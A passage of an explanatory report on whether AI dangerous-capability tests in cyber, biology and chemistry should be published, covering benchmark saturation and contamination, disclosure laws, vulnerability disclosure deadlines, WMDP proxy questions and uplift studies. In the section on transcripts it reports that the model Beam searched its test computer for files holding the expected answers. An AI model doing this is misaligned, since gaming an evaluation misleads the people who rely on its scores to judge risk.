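The notes describe these as pass@1 scores, which measure how often a single attempt succeeds. But AI World, a website that covers the same results, gives the Opus 4.6 figure as pass@30, which counts a task as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds only one time in five would score 99.9% on pass@30 if its attempts were independent (1 − 0.8³⁰). In both accounts, Mythos Preview got full marks on the first attempt.

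Anthropic had already concluded in the system card for Opus 4.6 that Cybench was "no longer useful for tracking capability progression", as AI World quotes it. The test is saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that they can't distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

Contamination may have contributed to these scores, since the solutions are online, but little direct evidence shows that models memorized them. Proving memorization would require searching the training data, which developers keep private, or reading transcripts closely for answers the model couldn't have worked out. The best documented case in cyber is still GPT-6 Astra's recall of a published browser flaw, rather than a competition puzzle, during ExploitBench.

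Most of the rise probably reflects real ability, because recent models also do well on tasks they can't have memorized. For example, Astra solved almost half the challenges in OpenAI's private Sandbox Bench, which involve previously unknown flaws.

Keeping a test private prevents contamination but not saturation, which weakens the argument for secrecy. The UK's AI Security Institute has seen its own cyber tests become saturated. The institute estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled about every 8 months, then later revised the figure to about 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends and saturated the tests.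 At a doubling time of 4.7 months, models would saturate a set of tasks four times as long as those they can handle today in about nine months, whether or not anyone published it.

Saturation has already misled people comparing models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains why some observers thought GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview in cyber. Some had tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Others had compared the released version on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum, which hid Mythos Preview's large lead in developing working attacks.

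Developers have responded with harder tests, some of them public. In the September 2026 summary for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic mentions an internal test suite and names four tests: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147. OpenAI describes the first two as public. Anthropic had also used CyberGym, whose 1,507 tasks require a model to reproduce known flaws in real open-source software. The shift away from Cybench is therefore at least as much from puzzles to real software as from public tests to private ones, though OpenAI has moved further toward private tests than Anthropic has.

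Biology benchmarks are also wearing out. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study from the research organization RAND, found that many tasks no longer reveal anything about differences between models. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is:

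P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. A question gives P × (1 − P) information about ability. This is 0.25 when the model has an even chance of answering correctly and about 0.01 when it has a 99% chance, so one well-matched question gives about as much information as 25 that are too easy. Ellison and colleagues found that some hard tasks still separate the models. Recent gains were concentrated in those tasks, which researchers also think are most relevant to real risks. Owners who want to protect their tests' measuring power should care most about these tasks and much less about the easy ones.

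### Commercial value and the law

Test owners also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Scale sells testing to governments, and Fenkell told FedScoop that the company could build similar benchmarks for any domain the government cares about. A customer has less reason to pay for a test that anyone can download. Scale's scientific and financial interests both favored withholding DualChem, so we can't infer from its decision that it acted for money, or which interest mattered more.

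Three sets of rules now require large AI developers to publish safety documents, and all of them allow developers to remove some material to protect such interests.

| Rules | Grounds tied to harm | Grounds tied to the owner | Other grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Public safety; national security | Trade secrets; the developer's cybersecurity | Compliance with federal or state law |
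| New York, RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | Public safety | Trade secrets | Privacy of employees and customers; information that other laws protect or control |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Keeping safeguards effective | Sensitive commercial information | None in the clause on public summaries |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would rewrite it to follow California's law more closely, so its final wording is nearer to the first row. The EU code is voluntary, and developers who sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

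These clauses list reasons for withholding that apply whatever the domain. All three sets of rules mention chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, but only where they define the dangers that developers must assess. A company in California could redact part of a cyber test as a trade secret and publish a biology test in full. The legislators evidently didn't think secrecy was necessary for biology but unnecessary for cyber. This fits the hazard and ownership explanations better than the inheritance explanation, although lawmakers may simply have borrowed standard wording from other disclosure laws.

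One provision of SB 53 would help outsiders tell the reasons for withholding apart. A developer that redacts a document must describe what it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. But this applies only to documents the developer must publish, such as its safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments. The law doesn't require developers to publish test questions. A company can leave them out of a summary without having to explain why, because leaving them out doesn't count as redaction.

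Fear of legal trouble is harder to document than fear of contamination because companies rarely admit to it, but the law does give them a reason to withhold details. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Each detail a developer publishes about a test is another statement someone could challenge. The Atomic Energy Act creates similar pressure to withhold details of AI tests for nuclear risks.

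### Private for two reasons at once

Someone who favors the hazard explanation can accept all of this and reply that a test may be private for two reasons. DualChem's questions would lose their value if models trained on them, and some of the answers might also help a poisoner. The owner's stated reason doesn't settle the matter, because a careful owner might mention only contamination to avoid drawing attention to dangerous information.

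What owners do with retired questions would be better evidence. Once every strong model answers a question correctly, the question measures almost nothing and has little commercial value. If the owner then publishes it, contamination was probably the main reason for secrecy, whereas keeping it private would make the hazard a more likely reason. Ellison and colleagues identified many uninformative biology tasks, and those not already public would make a good trial. The trial would be imperfect, because owners may also keep old questions private out of inertia, or to stop developers from training on a style that the replacements share.

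Whom the owner excludes also suggests why it is withholding the test. Preventing contamination requires keeping the questions from AI developers, though a university biologist who trains no models could see them. An owner trying to prevent misuse can share them with a developer's safety staff but not with the public. SecureBio's virology questions look more like a case of preventing misuse, since OpenAI ran them itself. If SecureBio had worried only about contamination, running every test on its own computers and sending back the score would have been safer. It may have relied on a contract instead, so this evidence is only suggestive.

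Contamination can explain only why developers withhold questions, answers and the transcripts that contain them. A model doesn't do better on a test after reading a description of who might carry out an attack, so OpenAI's refusal to publish its biological threat scenarios needs another explanation, such as the information hazards the company cites. Contamination also can't explain why nuclear results are withheld, because seeing a total score in training can't teach a model to pass the test.

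## Can the harm be repaired after disclosure?

As far as the hazards themselves go, the main reason to be more open about cyber tests is that people can repair software. A programmer may fix a flaw within days, and the same patch works on every computer that runs the program. Human bodies are much harder to protect. Even the Covid-19 vaccines, developed at record speed, took about 11 months to reach the public after researchers published the virus's genome.

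In the expected-harm formula, r, the share of harm defenders can prevent, is therefore usually higher for a software flaw than for a pathogen. But a rule set by domain works well only if nearly all cyber hazards are repairable and nearly all biological ones are not.

### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the practice OpenAI followed for Sandbox Bench, gives a software maker time to repair a flaw before attackers learn of it. It usually has four steps:

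1. The person who found the flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. The finder sets a deadline for publication.
3. The maker confirms the flaw, writes a patch and releases it to users.
4. The finder publishes the technical details, after the patch if all goes well, and without one if the deadline passes first.

A finder who gets no answer from the maker can ask a coordinator for help. The best known is CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University. According to *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, CERT/CC's staff check the report, decide whether to take the case, and try to reach the maker. CERT/CC introduced a 45-day disclosure deadline in October 2000 (CERT/CC, 2000) and still uses it.

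Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has allowed software makers more time. On November 13, 2026, Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) announced that the team would shorten its deadline in stages. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced faster cuts. Anthropic's full policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, lets software makers ask for 14 more days if they are making progress on a fix.

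| Organization | Deadline for publication | Wait after a patch | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | None stated | Sooner for flaws under attack or especially serious threats; later for changes to standards or core parts of an operating system |
| Project Zero | 90 days now; 60 from February 2, 2027; 30 from January 3, 2028 | None (up to 30 days under the previous policy) | Flaws under attack; flaws already public; requests from the maker to publish; rare hardware cases |
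| Anthropic, until the end of 2026 | 90 days | 45 days | 7 days for flaws under attack |
| Anthropic, from January 1, 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity; 45 for the rest | 30 days | 7 days for flaws under attack; longer for flaws that are hard to fix |

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* defends publishing unfixed flaws because people who find flaws often release them anyway, to force the maker to act, if they have no responsible route to publication. A deadline also gives the maker a reason to hurry, and publication lets users protect themselves, for example by turning off the affected feature.

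Security Magazine reported in 2020 that software makers were fixing flaws within the 90-day deadline set by Google's Project Zero in 97.7% of cases. This doesn't prove that the deadline caused the repairs, since there was no comparison group and Google can get a software maker's attention more easily than most others who report flaws.

Finders can also publish in stages. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero would publish the name of the affected product and the date the deadline expired within about a week of reporting a flaw, but keep the details private until that date.

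Greater severity can speed up disclosure in cybersecurity, but it limits disclosure in biology. CERT/CC tends to publish sooner when a threat is especially serious, and from January Anthropic will give makers less time to fix the worst flaws it finds than minor ones. In biology, the Frontier Model Forum advises sharing more dangerous results less widely. Both approaches make sense. If defenders can act on a warning, a serious flaw is a reason to warn them quickly, but if they can't, the warning mostly helps attackers. Silvanovich leaves severity out of Project Zero's deadlines because the damage a flaw could do doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it.

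### Why the deadlines are getting shorter

AI has made it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw while the maker is still working on a patch. Suppose attackers have a chance q of finding it in any given month. Their chance of finding it within n months is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If attackers have a 5% chance of finding the flaw in any 30-day period, they have a 14% chance of finding it within 90 days. If the 30-day chance is 30%, the 90-day chance is 66%, and shortening the deadline to 30 days lowers the risk to 30%. These rates are illustrative. Silvanovich and Anthropic both describe rediscovery as a growing problem, but neither gives a rate.

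A shorter deadline helps only if the maker can meet it. If a patch takes 60 days, a 30-day deadline lets any attacker read the details for a month before users can install the patch. Software makers raised this objection when Project Zero consulted them, which is why the team is phasing in the change. They also warned that some makers might stop trying to meet deadlines they considered impossible, or might fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones found by others.

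### After the patch

A patch protects only the computers it is installed on. Security researchers call the delay between a patch's release and its installation the "patch gap". During this time the patch can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what was wrong with the old one.

Language models have made this work much faster. Silvanovich thinks it is reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as its patch appears. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental support. It describes tests of Anthropic's models on flaws in the Firefox 147 browser that the next version had fixed. Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. According to Help Net Security's *Most of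 the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, Mythos Preview had 250 attempts, so it succeeded in 72% of them. However, it started from known crashes, and an attacker with only a patch would first have to find the flaw.

Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about what to do during the patch gap. Project Zero no longer gives users extra time after a patch, because Silvanovich thinks the delay creates a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic will still wait 30 days so users can install the fix. Silvanovich's argument is convincing when attackers have a strong model and know how to direct it, but a detailed write-up could still help less capable attackers, so Anthropic's wait probably does some good.

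Some flaws are hard to repair. Anthropic's examples are flaws in software that is difficult to update, such as software in critical infrastructure, and flaws that can't be fixed without changing a shared technical standard. Project Zero made exceptions to its deadline for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, and expects to make more. For these flaws, r may stay low for a long time, as it does for a pathogen without a treatment.

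### The flaws found by Claude Mythos

In 2026, Anthropic found flaws much faster than software makers could repair them. When it announced Mythos Preview on April 7, Carlini and colleagues wrote that the model had found thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws. Over 99% of all the flaws it had found were still unpatched. They described a few of the patched flaws in detail, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD, but withheld the technical details and the names of the affected projects for unpatched flaws.

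Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify, so they published hashes of documents about flaws and attacks they were keeping secret. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document. The same document always produces the same hash, even a tiny change produces a different one, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from its hash. When Anthropic releases a document, anyone can compute its hash and check that it matches the published one. The company promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

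Anthropic now keeps a public ledger with 7,349 of these hashes. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the ledger at first shows only a hash and a date for each flaw. Anthropic adds the severity ratings once it has told the project's maintainers about the flaw, and adds the project's name and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends.

A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the document since the hash became public, but not that the flaw is real or that its severity rating is correct. It is also weak evidence of when Anthropic found the flaw, because the ledger's dates come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the date the hash first appeared in the ledger.

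Outsiders can check the details of a flaw only after publication, and they may reach different conclusions from the company. In April, contractors working for Anthropic agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. Help Net Security later described a check of 27 findings, 14 of which had a severity mismatch, with the severity overstated in 13 of those. This is a good reason not to rely on ratings for unpublished flaws, although it doesn't show that the contractors were wrong, because the samples were different.

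The repairs have been slow. The table shows figures from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, which cover all Claude models, not only Mythos, from November 2025 to November 2, 2026.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models produced | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic reported to 680 open-source projects | 5,087 |
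| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Reported flaws with a patch | 629 |

By November, only about 12% of the reported flaws had a patch. In April, Anthropic had measured patches as a share of all the potential flaws it had found. By that measure, only about 1.7% had been patched almost seven months later. The 12% figure is fairer because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them, and it may rise as they work through recent reports.

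That figure is still far below the 97.7% that Project Zero reported in 2020. The two programs are not directly comparable, since Project Zero once found only a few flaws a year in some of its targets, while Anthropic has sent thousands of reports to open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Human review has also been a bottleneck. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month, faster than people could verify and fix them.

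Anthropic has also missed its own publication deadlines. On November 16, it acknowledged that it had not yet published some serious flaws it had reported to maintainers more than 90 days earlier, and it gave those maintainers another 30 days. The extension may well have been better for users than publishing on time. But a deadline puts less pressure on maintainers if they expect the finder to extend it.

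### The costs of hurried patching

Hurried patches can break the systems they are meant to protect. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. The Stack reports that in an earlier wave of updates, Microsoft had to hold back patches for Dell computers after customers had trouble installing them.

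*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a series of failures that month at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA), among others. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them.

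Most of the failures are weak evidence about security patches. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a defect in a network fix, but didn't tell the reporters what the fix was for. The NSA's outage has the clearest link to patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had failed to come back online after work to patch flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. AI had helped find those flaws. The NSA mentioned only scheduled maintenance.

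The outage attributed to a patch shows that even an agency with great technical expertise can have trouble with patches, though one case can't show how often they cause harm. Operators who fear an outage have a reason to test a patch before installing it, which lengthens the patch gap. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is not as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them. If he is right, r may fall in cyber until AI repair tools catch up. However, Anthropic says that software makers are releasing patches much more quickly than before.

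### A biological flaw with a patch

In *The Paraphrase Project*, researchers at Microsoft and their partners patched DNA-screening software that could miss AI-redesigned proteins. A missed order could lead to biological harm, but the flaw was in the software, so programmers could fix it.

When the researchers first sent redesigned sequences to four DNA companies in 2023, nearly all the potentially harmful ones passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025), a newspaper at MIT. They took a paper on the work to a workshop that October, where Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council, advised them not to distribute it.

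The researchers instead told the companies privately and published only after the patches, an approach that Microsoft Research calls a "cybersecurity-style response". *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reported that the patches greatly improved detection of the redesigned proteins most likely to work. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* puts the detection rate after the patch at 97%, so about 3% still got through. The improvement was clearly large, but its exact size is uncertain because the figures from before and after the patch may come from different sets of sequences.

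The researchers were much more cautious than Project Zero would have been with an ordinary software flaw. They waited about 14 months after their first technical report before releasing a preprint in December 2024, and they withheld the most sensitive material. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes tiered access to the data and methods, which the company set up with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Researchers have to request restricted material through IBBIS.

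Someone who finds a software flaw normally publishes the details once users have had time to install the patch. Publishing the details would be riskier here, because the patch fixed the screening software but did not make the proteins less dangerous. The patch also protects people only if the company that receives a DNA order uses good screening software and acts on its warnings. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* describes uneven performance among screening tools and serious lapses by DNA providers.

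The patch may not work forever either. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested four patched tools on a harder version of the problem. Two performed well without further changes, and upgraded versions of the other two did better than before. Earlier laboratory work with harmless proteins also suggested that current design tools might not be good enough to produce working proteins that evade the updated software. But today's screening mostly depends on resemblance to known threats, and Wittmann and colleagues expect it to fail if future tools can design working proteins that bear little resemblance to those threats. They published these conclusions but again made the supporting data available only on request through IBBIS.

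Anyone can download some biosecurity screening tests together with their answers, much as they can with Cybench. NIST (2025) released a set of sequences for testing whether screening software meets a basic standard, based on recommendations from the US Department of Health and Human Services. The test file identifies each sequence only by a number. A second public file has the answer key, with NIST's label for every sequence and a description from the database the sequence came from.

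NIST's set probably adds little risk because it draws on existing databases and tests for things that screening software should already catch. Publishing it also helps defenders because any DNA company can use it to check its software. A complete screening database would be more useful to attackers. SecureDNA, a screening project that began at MIT, encrypts its database so that nobody can use it as a guide to dangerous sequences, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

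### How far repair supports rules by domain

How much of the harm can be repaired after disclosure varies within each field. Software makers can often patch a browser flaw within weeks, but a flaw in a processor or a power station may last for years. In biology, programmers can update DNA screening much faster than doctors can protect a population against a new pathogen. A nuclear site can change its guard routes after a leak, but nobody can take back a leaked bomb design. Chemical suppliers can start checking orders for a newly recognized ingredient, but those checks don't help people who have already been poisoned.

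The domain is still a reasonable first guide to whether the harm can be repaired. Most public cyber tests use practice machines or old flaws that already have patches, while an answer key on handling viruses would help people do work whose effects can't be patched. This supports being open about cyber tests by default and cautious about biological ones.

A fixed rule for each field would fail in some of the most important cases. If testers published everything in cyber, they would release attacks on infrastructure that operators can't quickly update. If they withheld everything in biology, DNA synthesis companies would lose tests like NIST's, which help them find gaps in their screening. It would be better for testers to ask, for each item they might publish, whether anyone can repair the weakness and whether the repair will reach the people at risk before attackers can use the information.

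Whether the harm can be repaired also affects whether outsiders can ever check a secret result. Anthropic's hashes are useful because most software flaws eventually become safe to publish. SecureBio could publish a hash of its virology answer key today, but if the answers stay dangerous, it may never be able to release the key for the public to check against the hash.

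## Which parts of a test are hazardous?

An answer key on handling viruses may stay dangerous indefinitely, but it is only one part of a test. A rule against disclosing any part of a domain's tests also withholds the questions, method, transcripts and scores, some of which may be harmless. The best evidence on which parts are dangerous comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, because one team published questions in three domains and checked them differently in each.

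Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argued that existing tests of dangerous knowledge held back research on reducing the risk because they were private and covered only a few narrow scenarios. They spent more than $200,000 on a public alternative. Its current version has 3,668 four-option questions, with 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cyber and 408 in chemistry.

The Center for AI Safety's launch announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, lists 4,157 questions, but the team later shortened the set. The figures below refer to the shorter version, which is also the one in the UK government's library of AI tests, according to Inspect Evals' *WMDP*.

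### How the team chose its questions

Proxy questions work because related knowledge tends to go together. Someone who knows a dangerous fact usually knows the facts around it too, so a tester can ask about those instead. Li and colleagues looked for three relationships to the dangerous knowledge:

- A precursor is something people learn on the way to it. Questions about published research on making pathogens more transmissible stand in for knowledge of how to develop new viruses.
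- A neighbor is a less sensitive fact on the same topic. Questions about chemical synthesis range from harmless to very dangerous, so the team wrote some that come close to the boundary without crossing it.
- A component is one part of a larger whole. A cyberweapon needs several parts, such as a payload and a trigger, and a question can cover just one.

The team then took three steps to keep sensitive information out:

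1. Experts in each field flagged questions that they considered sensitive, and the team excluded them.
2. Two further experts judged each biology and chemistry question. The team skipped this step for cyber because most of the experts' concerns were about the other two domains.
3. Outside lawyers helped the team assess whether publication complied with US export controls.

The team therefore checked questions more carefully in some domains than in others, but decided whether to publish each question based on its content. Two expert reviews for each of the 1,681 biology and chemistry questions in the current version come to 3,362 judgments, which the project's budget covered.

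Several contributors to WMDP worked at SecureBio, and SecureBio's co-founder Esvelt was also an author. They helped publish WMDP's biology questions, while SecureBio withheld its own virology questions. This is evidence that the secrecy is not purely an inherited habit. The two sets may have been treated differently because WMDP mostly tests concepts, while SecureBio's questions test practical laboratory troubleshooting.

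### The 122 removed questions

The team removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive, between 7% and 9% of the biology set, depending on the version. It kept them as a private test, which made it possible to check whether the published questions are good proxies. If they are, a model should score about the same on both sets.

Zephyr-7B, a small open model from 2023, scored similarly on the two sets of questions, both before and after the team put it through unlearning. On the published biology questions, unlearning cut its score from 63.7% to 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

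This result suggests that a tester can withhold the most sensitive tenth of a biology test and publish the rest, which would measure nearly as well as the full test. If so, testers don't need to withhold the whole test to protect that tenth.

The evidence is thin, however. A score on 122 questions has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 percentage points either way, so the comparison could have missed a moderate gap. The agreement after unlearning is especially weak evidence because unlearning damaged the model's general knowledge of virology, which would make it fail sensitive and harmless questions alike. Its score on the introductory virology questions in MMLU, a broad academic exam, fell from 52.4% to 25.9%.

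The proxies might also overstate the danger of a stronger model, which could know everything in the published set and still lack the sensitive knowledge. Li and colleagues acknowledge that although a model with a low score on multiple-choice questions probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

### Questions and answer keys

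Nearly all the technical content of a multiple-choice test is in the questions and the options. The answer key, which people often think of as the dangerous part, contains very little information. Recording which of four options is correct takes two bits, so the key to all 1,273 biology questions fits into 2,546 bits, or about 318 bytes, roughly the size of a short paragraph.

Withholding only the answer key would therefore provide little protection, and even less as models improve. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), two models that anyone can download each scored about 86% on WMDP's biology questions. Someone with only the questions could use such a model to reconstruct most of the answers, though they wouldn't know which ones were wrong.

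A question can also reveal information without its answer. If a tester asks which of four temperatures would rescue a failing yeast culture, the reader learns that temperature is a likely cause of the failure. It therefore makes sense to withhold sensitive multiple-choice questions entirely, as the WMDP team did.

An open-ended request, such as one to fix a failed experiment, may be one sentence long and reveal nothing, while a correct answer could be a page of expert instructions. A tester could publish many such requests and keep only the answers private.

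Proxy questions can also be unsafe to publish. For one of its private tests, Meta had experts choose 15 low-risk organisms that resemble dangerous ones, write 60 full laboratory protocols for them, and turn these into 400 questions. Meta still puts this test in its "high risk" category, which is reasonable because a method that works on a low-risk organism may also work on a similar dangerous one. A proxy that more closely resembles the real thing measures dangerous knowledge better, but it also reveals more of that knowledge.

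### What WMDP still measures

Developers and researchers still use WMDP. Meta ran all three parts in 2026. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) uses the biology and cyber parts to test a new unlearning method, partly on the same Zephyr-7B model. But the biology part in particular is now little help in telling which of two good models knows more. The table compares GPT-4's scores in 2024 with those of the four open models in Meta's report.

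| Part of WMDP | Questions | Extra expert check | GPT-4 in 2024 | Four open models (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | Yes | 82.2% | 78.1% to 86.4% |
| Cyber | 1,987 | No | 55.3% | 61.4% to 70.5% |
| Chemistry | 408 | Yes | 64.7% | 64.6% to 76.5% |

In biology, the two best models were a tenth of a point apart, and the best beat GPT-4's score by about four points. Chemistry scores were more spread out, with 13 open models in the *Beam Model Technical Report* ranging from 58.6% to 78.2%. But the top three were within 1.2 points of one another, and with 408 questions the margin of error is about four points either way.

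A more serious problem with the cyber part is that its scores may not reflect hacking ability. Of the four models Meta compared, Llama 4 Maverick scored best on WMDP's cyber questions and gpt-oss-120b scored worst. But on Cybench, where models have to carry out attacks on practice machines, gpt-oss-120b solved 11 of the 40 tasks and Llama 4 Maverick solved 7. Four models with fairly close results are weak evidence, but they don't support using knowledge questions as a proxy for hacking ability.

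Keeping WMDP private would not necessarily have made it better at separating models. In a comparison of four Meta models, the format of the questions mattered more than whether they were private. The gap between the best and worst models was 8.3 points on WMDP's public biology questions and 7 points on a private Meta set, both with one right answer per question. It was 13.5 points on a related private set with several right answers per question, and 16.9 on SecureBio's virology questions, which also have several right answers.

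### A biological uplift study in public

Uplift studies involve more than questions and answers, so a tester might want to withhold more. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes one such study in considerable detail.

The study's 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly given access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

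Only four people with a model (5.2%) and five without one (6.6%) succeeded, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models may still have helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with a model succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, which narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The model group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the study can't rule out a substantial benefit.

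The Frontier Model Forum's tiers would by default restrict the detailed methods and analysis of a study like this to trusted networks, but Hong and colleagues published both. They reported the tasks, the participants' backgrounds, the rules for internet and model access, the statistical methods and the step-by-step results. They also disclosed that the models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

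The study's design made this openness possible. Participants produced a virus of a kind that researchers use in gene therapy, not a dangerous pathogen. They received only high-level goals and had to find the methods themselves, so the task descriptions contain no instructions for an attacker to copy. The most sensitive material was probably in the chat logs and search histories, which the results section summarizes. Readers learn, for example, that participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day. They also learn that the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, a finding they can understand without seeing the sequences.

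The trial also offers some indirect evidence on answer keys. A model that does well on biology benchmarks can supply far more answers than any one key, yet access to several such models did not significantly increase the number of novices who finished the work, so a key alone might help a novice very little. But experts have checked the answers in a key, and wrong answers were one of the participants' main difficulties. A short list of correct answers could be more useful than a long conversation with an unreliable model, and later models may be more reliable.

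Results can be very different for biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Contamination can affect human test subjects as well as models. A few participants in that study found some of the public questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting data early on one public benchmark.

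### Grading rules, transcripts and scores

The grading rules for an uplift study can be as hazardous as an answer key. Reflection, the company that built Beam, ran a trial in which 20 people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, another open model. Nobody did any laboratory work. To grade the plans, experts listed 14 things that a good plan should contain, which is close to an outline of the plan. They left out several key items so that the list would not become an information hazard.

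The omission made the list safer but the grades less meaningful, because a plan could earn full marks while missing something essential. It probably didn't affect the conclusion here, since 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, but it could matter a great deal with a stronger model and higher scores. An alternative is to grade with a complete private list and publish a shortened one.

Reflection also named the virus, although the Frontier Model Forum advises removing such names from sample questions. The attention hazard was small because scientists had already reconstructed it and publicly described the work.

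Transcripts are harder to judge as a whole because they mix harmless and hazardous passages. Reflection's staff read the transcripts of a DNA-design task and reported that the model Beam had searched the test computer for files that might contain the expected answers, but found none. Readers can learn this without seeing any of the DNA designs.

An attacker could use test scores to choose a model, even though the scores contain no technical instructions. Reflection published the names and scores of all 13 open models on SecureBio's test of laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. Its own model, Beam, came first with 61%. The top five models were within one point of one another, so the ranking gives an attacker little reason to choose one of them over the others. Publishing the scores would be riskier if one freely available model were far ahead of the rest.

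### Sorting biological data by hazard

Regulators could sort material by its content instead of applying one rule to a whole domain. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a system for data used to train biological AI models, with five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) based on what a model could learn from the data.

| Level | What a model could learn |
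|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of special concern; this covers the vast majority of biological data |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| BDL-2 | Certain traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect |
| BDL-3 | Certain traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread |
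| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural forms |

BDL-0 data would remain open, and controls would tighten with each level. For especially sensitive data, researchers would send their code to a secure computer and receive only results that had passed a check. The rules would apply only to new data, because nobody can take back what is already online. Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a major outbreak, when fast sharing saves lives, an exception that a rule based on the domain alone couldn't make.

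Experiments give the levels some support. The biological models ESM3 and Evo 2 did worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left viral data out of training. Further training on viruses that infect humans then improved Evo 2's predictions about them. But the system is based on the assumption that a model learns mainly what its data directly describe. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models can predict from genetic sequences alone how well a virus will thrive, and that the levels would need revising if models generalize well from such limited data.

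The proposal has attracted interest, but less formal support than some coverage implies. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework, but Bloomfield and colleagues say the researchers endorsed the general idea of data controls.

Test owners could borrow the approach even though it was designed for training data. A question about an ordinary laboratory method would be at the lowest level and could be public, while one about making a virus spread more easily would be at the highest and stay private. The levels would need some adjustment, because a large table of measurements may teach a model a lot but be useless to a human reader, while a single practical tip may help a person a lot but teach a model little.

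### Harmless items in combination

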